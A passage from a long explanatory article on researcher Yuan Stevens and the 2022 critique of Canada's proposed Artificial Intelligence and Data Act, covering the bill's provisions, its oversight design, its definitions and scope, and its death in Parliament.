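# Yuan Stevens on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and Technology Policy

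## Yuan Stevens, the 2022 report and the bill it criticized

Yuan Stevens is a Canadian legal and policy researcher who works on technology, cybersecurity and human rights. In November 2022, Stevens and five co-authors published a critique of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed federal law to regulate artificial intelligence in Canada's private sector. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022 and which died in January 2025 before passing the House of Commons. Canada has passed no general AI law since. Its legislators still face most of the choices the critique examined, such as whether a minister or an independent regulator should enforce the rules, and whether the rules should apply to government bodies.

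### Career and institutions

Stevens first trained as a teacher, earning a music education degree at Western University in 2011 and an education degree at the University of Toronto in 2013. Stevens then earned common law and civil law degrees at McGill University in Montreal in 2017, and a master of laws with a concentration in law and technology at the University of Ottawa in 2022. According to *Yuan Y. Stevens*, a profile by Concordia University's Feminist Media Studio, Stevens began researching AI governance in 2017 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. In 2021 and 2022, according to the University of Ottawa's *Yuan Stevens*, Stevens did the supervised practice that Ontario requires of new lawyers at the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a technology law clinic at the university.

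The job that led most directly to Stevens's AIDA critique was policy lead on technology, cybersecurity and democracy at the Ryerson Leadership Lab, a policy institute at what was then Ryerson University in Toronto. The Lab and Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, the university's cybersecurity centre, together ran the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, an initiative for research and public debate on digital security and privacy. Ryerson became Toronto Metropolitan University in April 2022, and the Leadership Lab is now called the Dais, so the group's work can appear under any of these names.

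The Royal Bank of Canada sponsored the Exchange, which disclosed this in its publications and promised independent findings. The sponsorship is relevant because a large bank might well have had to comply with AIDA. But the AIDA critique called for a stricter law with a stronger regulator, which a company trying to lighten its own obligations would be unlikely to want.

Stevens later became an academic associate at McGill's Centre of Genomics and Policy, studying the ethical and legal side of AI. The latest position that can be confirmed is senior manager of external relations at the Children's Aid Foundation of Canada, according to Data & Society's undated profile, *Yuan Stevens*. Stevens is also an affiliate of Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation.

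Before AIDA, much of Stevens's writing was about face recognition and the position of people who find and report security flaws. Face recognition comes up again in the AIDA critique. Stevens wrote nearly all of the longer pieces with co-authors. The only publication on the AI bill that Stevens wrote alone is an opinion article from May 2024 in *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa political newspaper. The headline's argument was that Canada needed to get its AI law right from the start.

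### What Bill C-27 contained

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have enacted AIDA and two other statutes. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the federal privacy law for the private sector. The other statute would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions under the CPPA and to impose penalties for some CPPA violations.

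The privacy parts followed an earlier privacy bill, C-11, which the government introduced in November 2020 and which died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* presented the CPPA as a response to feedback on previous proposals. AIDA had no such predecessor. The 2021 federal budget and the mandate letter of the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry had mentioned a new data commissioner, but neither described the law that this official would serve under. The minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it. ISED promotes the Canadian AI industry and would also have administered the new law.

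In the law review article *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa distinguishes three levels of rules in AIDA. Some duties concerned the use of anonymized data in AI systems. Others applied to the design, development and supply of AI systems generally. The heaviest applied to "high-impact" systems, which the bill left for later regulations to define. Regulations are detailed legal rules that the government makes under a statute without a new vote in Parliament. AIDA left so much to them that Scassa called the bill "challenging to fully understand".

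Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, one of the examples of a high-impact system that ISED later gave. The company would first have had to assess whether its product counted as high-impact. If it did, the company would have had to:

- identify the risks of harm and of biased results, take measures to reduce them, and monitor whether the measures worked;
- keep records of its assessment and its measures;
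- publish a plain-language description of the system and of how it was managing the risks;
- notify the minister if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could also have ordered an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken certain of these rules. The company would not have needed approval before putting the software on the market. How demanding its duties were would have depended on regulations not yet written.

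Besides these duties, the bill would have created three criminal offences. The first was possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system if the information came from an illegal act. The second was making a system available, without lawful excuse, while knowing or being reckless about whether it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, if that harm or damage then occurred. The third was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if the loss then occurred. The second and third offences depended on the supplier's state of mind as well as on actual harm, so a firm that carelessly sold a discriminatory hiring tool would probably have committed neither and would have been liable only under the regulatory duties.

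### The 2022 report

Christelle Tessono, Yuan Stevens, Momin M. Malik, Sonja Solomun, Supriya Dwivedi and Sam Andrey published their critique, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, on 2 November 2022, two days before members of Parliament began their main debate on the bill. They described their work as a collaboration between the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, and Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

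It is a short commentary on the text of a bill. The authors collected no data of their own. They read AIDA and the CPPA clause by clause against each other, and against the European Union's draft AI Act and proposals then before the United States Congress, and they drew on other people's research, for example on how well audits work when the audited company picks the auditor. Their five headline recommendations were these:

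- **Consultation:** ISED should formally consult researchers, lawyers, community advocates and groups representing marginalized populations.
- **Oversight:** The AI and Data Commissioner, whom the bill placed under the minister, should be an independent agent of Parliament, with an independent tribunal to administer penalties.
- **Government:** AIDA should apply to government institutions, which the bill exempted.
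- **Definitions:** The CPPA and AIDA should share one definition of AI or algorithmic systems that does not depend on particular techniques.
- **Human rights:** The bill should prohibit some uses of AI outright, including most automated identification of people from their faces, give individuals ways to object and appeal, and protect children by default.

Some of these proposals would have changed much more of the bill than others. Parliament could have harmonized two definitions with a few amendments. Making the commissioner independent, or bringing federal departments under the act, would have changed the design of the scheme, and a proper consultation would have meant pausing a bill already before the House. Tessono and colleagues nonetheless wrote as supporters of an AI law. They welcomed the government's "initial efforts" and proposed repairs. *How to Fix Canada's Proposed Artificial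 Intelligence Act*, which members of the team wrote for Tech Policy Press, similarly called AIDA "an important and encouraging first step".

Two of the three institutions, the Dais and the McGill centre, returned to the subject with a roundtable in October 2023. They set out their position that December in the Dais' *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), while the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) was studying the bill. They repeated the earlier concerns about definitions, the exemption for public institutions and the commissioner's dependence on the minister. They also objected to the bill's focus on harm to individuals and asked for the law to cover harm to groups and communities. The submission's arguments continue the 2022 work, but they are not Stevens's own, because the two institutions took sole responsibility for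 it.

### The bill's course through Parliament

The government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, opened the second-reading debate on 4 November. On 24 April 2023 the House approved the bill in principle, in two recorded votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to INDU. These dates and votes come from the Parliament of Canada's official record, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), which also lists 34 committee meetings on the bill between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024.

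The 2022 report criticizes AIDA as tabled. In late 2023, while hearings were under way, Champagne proposed amendments that offered to fill some of the gaps the report had identified, but the committee never finished its clause-by-clause review and the amendments never became law.

According to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-27*, a timeline of Canadian AI policy, the committee paused that review on 29 May 2024, and in November members confirmed that it would stay paused until at least February 2025. The tracker mentions only one later meeting on the bill, on 26 September, but Parliament's record lists three that month. The bill never reached report stage, the next step in the House, or the Senate.

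Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the date Parliament's own record gives for the end of the session. AIDA died with it, without ever being defeated in a vote. Prorogation ends a session and any government bills that have not passed, but the same Parliament can meet again. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026), an article from a Canadian law firm, instead attributes the bill's death to the dissolution of Parliament in 2025. Dissolution ends the Parliament itself and leads to an election, and it came in March 2025, more than two months after the bill had died.

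### AI law in Canada at the end of 2026

Canada still has no comprehensive AI statute. Companies that build or use AI must follow general laws on privacy, discrimination, employment and consumer protection, and some narrower rules that Osler lists. Quebec's privacy law requires organizations to be open about decisions made exclusively by automated processing of personal information, and lets people have a human review them. Since 1 January 2026, Ontario has required employers to disclose when they use AI to screen job applicants. The seller of hiring software in the earlier example would therefore face some legal limits today, but they vary by province, and no federal law would require it to assess the system's risks in advance.

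A federal directive in place since 2019 requires government departments to assess the impact of automated decision-making systems before using them. CIPPIC's *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in Canada* (2026) points out that departments assess their own compliance, with no audit or enforcement, and that individuals have no right to enforce the directive.

*Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that new federal bills arrived in June 2026, in the same weeks as a national AI strategy. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, revives the privacy half of C-27. According to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, it would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and give a new commissioner authority over private-sector privacy, but it contains neither the tribunal nor anything resembling AIDA. The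 bill was at second reading in the House that summer.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, comes closer to regulating AI directly. It would place a legal duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, under a new Digital Safety Commission. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill was still before the House heritage committee on 5 December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected the committee to take up amendments in the new year, and noted that the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. Even if it becomes law, C-34 will cover much less than AIDA would have, because it leaves out systems that companies use to make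 decisions about people, such as hiring software.

It is unclear whether the government intends to fill that space. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" but pointed to measures already taken, including $50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute. INDU has studied the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in what it calls strategic industries, under a motion it adopted in September 2025. It held its last meeting for the study on 16 June 2026, and Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, expected a report once the House returned in the fall.

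Advisers disagree about how much new law Canada now needs. Osler recommends enforcing existing laws first, then filling specific gaps through each sector's regulators, with a flexible statute in reserve for unforeseen harms. CIPPIC, the clinic where Stevens had trained, asked INDU in June 2026 for federal legislation modelled on the EU's AI Act, with rights for individuals and coverage of government. It called AIDA "an important first attempt" but advised Parliament against reintroducing it, citing criticism of the bill's definitions, governance structure and enforcement.

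## Who would write and enforce the rules

Under AIDA as tabled, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would have had a role in nearly every stage of regulation. The minister's department drafted the bill, and the minister would have led work on the regulations that filled in its details and chosen the official who helped enforce it. The same department was funding the AI industry. Stevens and co-authors objected to the minister's role at each of these stages.

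### Drafting and consultation

A senior department official testified, in a record on openparliament.ca, that ISED officials wrote Bill C-27 with the Department of Justice to meet objectives set by ministers and cabinet. This is a normal process, but Tessono and colleagues complained that the public had no part in it. They knew of one consultation on AIDA, with the government's AI advisory council, and could find no public record of what its members had said. ISED had recently held consultations on a national quantum strategy and on bankruptcy rules, so it had the means to hold one on AI.

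They feared that the government would again fail to consult, because the minister would also be in charge of the regulations and any later consultation would be at the minister's discretion. The journalist Erica Ifill had already linked the lack of consultation to the bill's failure to acknowledge systemic racism and sexism in AI. Following Ifill, they asked ISED to publish its internal analysis of how the bill would affect different groups. They also quoted Mardi Witzel of the company NuEnergy.ai, who had asked how a ministry that funds AI companies could enforce rules against them impartially. ISED's explanatory paper of March 2023, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, put federal spending on the national AI strategy at $568 million.

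Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of INDU, responded to the complaint about consultation on 14 February 2024. He counted more than 300 meetings and consultations by the government, 20 committee meetings, 86 witnesses and 59 written briefs, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024). The regulations would bring two more years of consultation. But these figures covered all of Bill C-27, including its privacy half, and the committee held its hearings after the government had settled the bill's design. Jim Balsillie, the technology entrepreneur who founded the Centre for Digital Rights, told the same meeting that the consultations had been overwhelmingly with industry and had followed the bill's introduction. The Assembly of First Nations had separately complained that the government had not consulted First Nations, and the committee agreed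 that day to ask the minister whether this was true.

### Deciding which systems are high-impact

The bill originally defined a high-impact system as one that meets the criteria "established in the regulations", as shown in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up text by the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall. Cabinet would have made the most important regulations, and the minister would have made some narrower ones, such as those on record-keeping. The law firm BLG (2022) noted that the minister could delegate any power under the act except the power to make regulations.

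Once the criteria existed, each company would have judged whether its own system met them. A seller of hiring software that decided its product was not high-impact would have had no duty to reduce the risks, publish a description or report harm. The minister could have demanded the company's records, but would first have needed some reason to examine them.

The 2022 report deals with this only briefly. Tessono and colleagues observed that the government had yet to write the rules on reducing risk and that the duty to report harm covered only systems the provider itself considered high-impact. They added, citing the law professor Teresa Scassa, that the bill classified systems by impact and not by risk. Impact is how serious a system's consequences can be, while risk also includes how likely they are. Two systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first could do equally serious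 harm, even if one makes mistakes ten times as often. ISED's companion document later listed factors it would consider, including evidence of risk, the severity of possible harm, the scale of use and whether people could opt out. That would have addressed much of Scassa's concern, but the list was not binding.

The Dais and the McGill centre made a fuller argument in their 2023 submission, which is not Stevens's own work. They wanted Parliament to put the factors for choosing high-impact systems into the act, along with a minimum list of such systems that the government could extend by regulation. They welcomed the list Champagne had outlined by then, because companies would no longer decide alone which systems were high-impact, but worried that it omitted areas such as financial services and immigration.

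They also argued that a focus on high-impact uses misses harm done while a system is being built. Facebook developed its face recognition system DeepFace with 4 million images from 4,000 users, without asking for their consent. Workers who label violent or abusive material to train automated filters can develop depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The worry about financial services seems partly misplaced, since the list that Champagne published in full covered decisions on whether to provide someone a service and at what price, which would appear to include loans. Harm during development is harder to address with any list of uses, because such a list classifies systems by their purpose rather than by how companies build them.

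### The commissioner and the alternatives

The minister would have designated a senior ISED official as the AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have had only the enforcement powers that the minister chose to delegate. A commissioner who wanted to pursue a company that the department was supporting would have needed the minister's backing.

Tessono and colleagues contrasted this with the Commissioner of Competition, who enforces the Competition Act and several labelling laws. Cabinet appoints that commissioner, who does not report directly to the minister. The comparison is a good one because the Competition Bureau belongs to ISED administratively and also polices businesses that the department wants to see grow. But the 2022 report's summary says the AI commissioner needs to be an agent of Parliament, and the Commissioner of Competition is not one. The difference is in who makes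 the appointment. As the Dais explains, the government must consult all party leaders and win a vote in one or both houses to appoint an officer such as the Auditor General or the Privacy Commissioner. That officer then answers to Parliament. For a cabinet appointment, the responsible minister recommends a candidate after an open selection process.

The bill also allowed the minister to set up an advisory committee, in which the authors found four faults:

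- The bill had no terms of reference for it, so it might meet only when the minister wished and never publish its advice.
- It would have no budget or investigators, and its members would not work for it full time.
- It might duplicate the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the government had created in 2019 partly to help Canadians benefit from the growth of the AI sector.
- It could not enforce anything.

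The committee's lack of terms of reference was a real defect, but easy to fix. Its lack of staff and enforcement powers is normal for an advisory committee, and would matter only if the committee had to make up for a weak regulator. The authors compared it with what the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill then before the US Congress, would have set up. The bill would have created a technology bureau of at least 50 people inside the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and added 25 enforcement staff elsewhere in the agency. Their European comparison fits less well, because the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board would mainly have helped national authorities and the European Commission apply the rules.

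They then offered three ways to make oversight independent. Parliament could turn the Privacy Commissioner from an ombudsperson into a regulator able to open inquiries into AI systems without waiting for a complaint. It could create a new tribunal to administer AIDA, set standards for audits and take unlawful products off the market. Or it could avoid duplication by extending the tribunal already planned under Bill C-27 for privacy cases.

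Only the Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament. Cabinet usually appoints the members of federal tribunals, and tribunals ordinarily decide cases that someone else has investigated. The planned privacy tribunal was an appeal body, so extending it to AI would not have settled who would investigate AI companies. The summary seems to refer to a combination in which an agent of Parliament investigates and an independent tribunal imposes penalties. That would have worked much like the system Bill C-27 proposed for privacy, but the body of the report never describes it.

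Balsillie also suggested using the existing office of the Privacy Commissioner, which reported directly to Parliament, but wanted to scrap the tribunal as a needless layer between the regulator and the courts.

The authors cite the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which investigates outbreaks and coordinates recalls, as an example of strong regulatory powers. Their notes add that companies carry out most recalls voluntarily and that a minister can order one if a company refuses. This example complicates the case against giving ministers enforcement powers, because it shows that a minister's power to order a product off the market is compatible with serious inspection. It matters more whether inspectors can open a case and publish their findings without the minister's permission.

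### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

If the minister had ordered an audit, the company would have paid for it, and either the company or an independent auditor would have carried it out. Tessono and colleagues wrote that the company could have chosen between the two. However, ISED's companion document listed ordering an independent audit among the minister's powers, which suggests that the minister could have required an independent auditor. The company would still have picked the auditor and, unless later regulations prevented it, could have picked a firm run by a friend or relative.

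An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. As evidence, the authors cite a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

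Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

Tessono and colleagues attribute this to paying auditors from a common pool. But the experiment also changed who chose the auditor, whether anyone checked the work and, later, whether auditors earned more for being accurate, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. A law that moved audit fees into a public fund but let companies keep choosing their auditors, and had no one repeat the tests, might achieve much less.

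The conflict of interest would be the same for AI, but the remedy is harder to copy. Pollution has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, and a second technician can repeat the reading. Two honest auditors of a hiring tool could disagree about how to measure bias and which applicants to test the tool on. The authors acknowledge that AI auditing has no settled professional code and that it is unclear whether computer scientists, statisticians or others should oversee it. Until there are agreed methods, a regulator will struggle to tell a lenient audit from a careful one that used a different test. The experiment therefore supports their proposal for an independent body to set audit standards and accredit auditors at least as much as it supports changing who pays.

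### ISED's defence and the 2023 amendments

ISED defended the bill's design in its companion document. It wanted to define high-impact systems by regulation so that the definition could be precise, fit with foreign rules and change with the technology. The first regulations would take about two years: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of consultation on the draft and three before they took effect. The government also argued that because AI regulation was so new, enforcement decisions would have important consequences for policy, and that the same minister should direct policy and enforcement in the early years. As safeguards, the commissioner's work would be separate from ISED's other activities, and federal prosecutors, not the minister, would decide whether to bring charges.

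The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave technical detail to regulations, but the bill could still have named the obvious categories, such as hiring, and let cabinet add to them, as the minister proposed later that year. Policy staff and enforcers can also stay in close contact without one minister directing both, since an independent regulator can report what it learns.

The companion document satisfied few critics. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called it an "information and marketing document" that left the fundamental criticisms unanswered. *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that start-up founders had told The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, that they worried about a law that had so little detail but carried fines of up to $10 million or three percent of revenue. By October,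 businesses and digital rights advocates were both calling the term "high-impact" too vague, according to *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* (Hemmadi, 2023).

Champagne sent INDU the full text of the amendments on 28 November 2023. In the accompanying guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged complaints that the bill gave the minister too many powers and that enforcement might conflict with the department's economic priorities. The amendments would have moved several powers from the minister to the commissioner. They would also have listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment decisions; access to services and their price; biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind; the moderation and ranking of online content; health care and emergency services; decisions by courts and administrative bodies;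 and policing.

| Question | Bill as tabled, 2022 | Proposed amendments, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as high-impact? | Systems that meet criteria in later regulations | Seven classes of use in the act, which cabinet could change |
| Who judges a particular system? | The company | The company, but the commissioner could demand its assessment and disagree |
| Who can order an audit? | The minister, on reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules | The commissioner, on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken them or was likely to |
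| Who carries out the audit? | The company or an auditor it hires | The company, an auditor it hires or the commissioner |
| Who can order a company to fix or withdraw a system? | The minister | The minister |
| Who chooses the commissioner? | The minister | The minister |

These substantial changes would have let the commissioner enter business premises, copy data and test systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. Before changing the list of classes, cabinet would have had to weigh specified factors, including effects on human rights and the severity of possible harm. The Dais and the McGill centre had asked for something close to this requirement.

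But the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and if the minister had left the post vacant, all the commissioner's powers would have reverted to the minister. A company could also still have arranged and paid for its own audit. The amendments added a similar arrangement for general-purpose systems, meaning AI designed for use in many fields. Before releasing one, a company would have had to ensure that a qualified third party assessed its compliance, but nothing in the text stopped the company from choosing and paying the assessor.

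Industry had mixed reactions to the added detail. Developers had told ISED that they feared being held responsible for what happened after they passed a system on. In response, the amendments set separate duties for those who build, supply and operate AI. One member of INDU recalled at the February 2024 meeting that large technology companies had objected to the inclusion of content moderation. The companies also told the committee that risk depends on how a system is used, an argument for narrower classes.

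### Tessono's testimony

Christelle Tessono, the lead author of the 2022 report, appeared before INDU at that February meeting as an individual and drew on the joint work. Tessono said that the commissioner's new investigative powers were "far from enough" and that the commissioner should also be able to audit companies without prior suspicion, receive complaints, impose penalties, propose regulations and take unlawful systems off the market. The 2022 report had called for an agent of Parliament, but Tessono asked only for a cabinet appointment, like that of the Commissioner of Competition. The Dais and the McGill centre had treated this as second-best, and Andrey, another co-author of the 2022 report, had told the committee that a parliamentary appointment would be ideal.

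Andrey and Tessono both wanted a formal complaints process and audits that did not require prior suspicion, and the amendments provided for neither. Andrey called "reasonable grounds", the threshold for an audit, a very high bar. The phrase is common in Canadian law, and the greater difficulty was probably finding the grounds. People turned down for a job often cannot tell that software ranked them, let alone that it did so unfairly. Without formal complaints or routine inspections, the commissioner would have relied heavily on company disclosures, the press and other regulators.

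Tessono also wanted a parliamentary committee to review the act regularly, with public hearings, starting a year after it came into force, and the minister to respond within 90 days. The commissioner would report to Parliament each year, whereas the amendments required only an annual report on a public website. Tessono's main recommendation, however, was to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and improve it through public consultation, as 45 organizations and experts had urged in an open letter the previous September.

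Turnbull questioned whether people needed more protection than the bill already gave them, arguing that a company that used someone's biometric data without express consent would be breaking the law and would face penalties. Tessono replied that contesting the use of personal data while working at Princeton had been exhausting, even with expert knowledge and the university's resources, and that a single mother or a teenager would find it much harder. Without an independent commissioner to look for violations, Tessono said, people would have to enforce their rights through the courts at their own expense.

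## Which systems, institutions and harms the law would cover

Stevens and co-authors objected to AIDA's scope because the bill defined AI in two inconsistent ways, exempted federal institutions and left nearly every use of the technology legal. Even an independent enforcer could not have used the law to protect people from systems, organizations and harms that it did not cover.

### Two definitions of AI in one bill

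The CPPA regulated an "automated decision system", any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". AIDA regulated an "artificial intelligence system", which had to work at least partly autonomously, process data related to human activities, and generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. Each definition also listed techniques, ending with a catch-all for others. The CPPA's list, which Sookman set out in *CPPA problems and criticisms* (2022), included rules-based systems and regression analysis, a standard statistical method. AIDA's list, in the text that Deeth Williams Wall marked up, included genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning.

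Tessono and colleagues argued that the mismatch could leave a person with recourse under only one of the laws. Their main example, which they credit to Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, is a decision that never required human judgment. Suppose a social media company uses software to choose which posts each user sees first. No employee made that choice before, so the software arguably neither assists nor replaces a human decision-maker, and the CPPA's rules on automated decisions would not apply. AIDA would have covered the software because the software makes recommendations from data about what people do.

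The example depends on a narrow reading of "replaces". A court could decide that software replaces human judgment whenever it does a task that would otherwise require it. Even on Mayer's reading, AIDA would have done little for the user, since it gave individuals no rights and its main duties concerned high-impact systems. But the user would have lost the CPPA's right to an explanation, and there is no obvious reason for that right to depend on whether a person used to do the job. The authors also described the reverse case, in which a system processes data about institutions or machines and only the CPPA could apply. That case would probably be rarer, because the CPPA governs only personal information.

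They also feared that a company could escape either law by claiming that its method was not on the list, or was statistics rather than AI. The catch-all phrases made this harder than they suggest, although courts sometimes limit such phrases to things that resemble the listed items. Sookman, by contrast, thought the definition of an automated decision system was so broad that it would cover even a 20-year-old spreadsheet formula that contributed marginally to a decision. He worried that many organizations would not know where to start complying.

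Tessono and colleagues wanted both laws to share one definition, based on what systems produce, such as predictions and recommendations, rather than on the technique they use. This definition would cover a good deal of ordinary statistics, which they seem to have intended. They explain in their appendices that machine learning searches data for correlations and uses them to predict, and that insurers and lenders did the same long before machine learning. An insurer that may not use race can still charge some customers more based on postal code, which often tracks race because of past segregation, and the effect on those customers is the same whether the insurer uses regression or a neural network.

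A definition based on output alone would also cover a tide forecast. The authors were concerned about decision rules "learned from data", which can fail when the data are unrepresentative or circumstances change. That concern suggests a narrower definition, which would include regression but exclude hand-written formulas, though a hand-written formula for ranking welfare claims can also be unfair. Any broad definition therefore needs a second test to pick out the uses that matter. AIDA's test was "high-impact" and the CPPA's was "significant impact", but the bill defined neither term.

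The minister's 2023 amendments took much the same approach as the authors. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposed that AIDA cover any technological system that uses a model to generate output by making inferences, whatever the technique. The department thought inference would distinguish AI from other computing. But regression also uses a model to make inferences, so the new wording would probably have covered it.

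### The exemption for government

AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions. In their *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022), Charland, Savoie and van den Berg of the Library of Parliament write that it also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency. Cabinet could have added the heads of other federal or provincial agencies to this list by regulation.

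Tessono and colleagues gave two examples of what this would leave out. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, had unlawfully used the services of Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photographs it had copied from the internet. The Department of National Defence had used two AI hiring services and, according to the federal privacy commissioner, had skirted federal rules in doing so.

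In both examples, rules already existed but were weak in practice, and the institution seems to have broken or avoided them. As Scassa reads the bill, AIDA could still have placed duties on a company that supplied AI to government, but not on the institution that bought it, and it would not have covered software that a department built for itself. Clearview might have had to assess its product's risks, but AIDA would not have restricted whose photographs the police searched for. Scassa also points out that the defence exclusion covered recruitment and staff management, which have no obvious need for secrecy. The EU's draft AI Act, by contrast, excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes.

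The government answered that its departments already had their own rules. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada pointed to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making and to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which binds government more strictly than business. It added that AIDA would still apply to commercial systems sold to police, courts and health authorities. The difference under the Charter is real, but a person usually has to go to court to use it, after the harm has happened and with some evidence of how the system worked.

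The directive requires departments to give notice when they use an automated system, as a member of Parliament noted in a record on openparliament.ca. It also requires them to tell people about any existing means of challenge, but it does not create new ones. The 2022 report, which described the directive as full of gaps, therefore slightly overstated the problem when it said that individuals had no recourse under it. According to CBA National's *Making AI legislation work for Canadians*, a section of the Canadian Bar Association warned that excluding government could make it harder and more expensive for ordinary people to seek judicial review of federal decisions that involve AI.

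### Whether the constitution required the exemption

Tessono and colleagues wrote that there was "no legal or constitutional reason" to exempt federal institutions. This is correct, because Parliament can regulate federal departments and already does so through the Privacy Act, which governs how they handle personal information.

However, deleting the exemption alone would have achieved little. Scassa explains that AIDA rested mainly on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade and commerce, and its duties applied only to activities in the course of such trade. A department that builds software to assess benefit claims is not engaged in trade. Parliament would have had to write separate duties for government and rely on its authority over federal institutions. The same problem applies to the brief from LEAF, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, which asked Parliament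 to include government by removing the section that contained the exemption.

The 2022 report also recommends that AIDA apply to "all government institutions", which goes further than the report's argument. According to Scassa, a federal law cannot constitutionally regulate provincial governments or their in-house activities. Most hospitals, schools and local police forces would therefore have needed provincial rules.

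Even AIDA's coverage of the private sector was open to challenge. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* argued that the federal government has no jurisdiction over, for instance, a computer science professor doing basic research, and cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision on environmental assessment as a warning. Yet the article argued that AI legislation should cover the public sector, because a government with guns poses much higher risks than a bank or a grocery store.

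### Harm to individuals and harm to groups

AIDA recognized harm only to individuals, whether physical, psychological, economic or to their property. It dealt separately with "biased output", meaning output that disadvantages an individual without justification on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

Scassa criticizes these definitions for focusing on individual, quantifiable harm. If hiring software rejects Black applicants more often, one applicant loses a job, but a community may also suffer continued poverty and alienation, which are harder to measure and which AIDA's definition of harm left out. Bias is also hard to prove from a single case. A rejected applicant can rarely show that bias caused the rejection, but comparing rejection rates across thousands of applicants may reveal it. The bill's definition of bias allowed companies to make that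 comparison but did not clearly require it. Scassa notes that the government's own directive is better because it calls for departments to consider the rights, health and economic interests of communities as well as individuals.

The 2022 report contains little on this. A note in Tessono and colleagues refers readers to Scassa on the bill's "somewhat obsessive focus on the individual", and the Dais and the McGill centre later developed the point. Tessono and colleagues' own contribution was to ask whether output is biased if it accurately reflects an unequal society, as the insurer's postal code prices may do. AIDA's phrase "without justification" left that question to regulators and courts, who would have had to make a moral judgment because better data could not settle it.

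Other scholars wanted to look beyond harm to groups. *Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, distinguishes individual and collective harm from societal harm, such as damage to elections or the rule of law, which can affect people whom no system has assessed. Gillian Hadfield, also a legal scholar, told members of Parliament that AIDA, like the EU's law, took a product safety approach, according to a record on openparliament.ca. That approach focuses on whether one company's product can hurt someone. Hadfield thought it unsuited to autonomous agents that buy, sell and run websites, where many systems acting at once may cause the damage. Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber wanted a new law that also dealt with monopolies and workers' rights, according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*.

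These wider harms are real, but enforceable duties about them are harder to write. A company can test whether its hiring tool rejects women more often than men, but it cannot easily find out how much the tool adds to national inequality, and a fine for failing to prevent that would be difficult to defend in court. Group harm that shows up in a company's own results seems the easiest of these to add to a law like AIDA.

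### Why transparency was not enough

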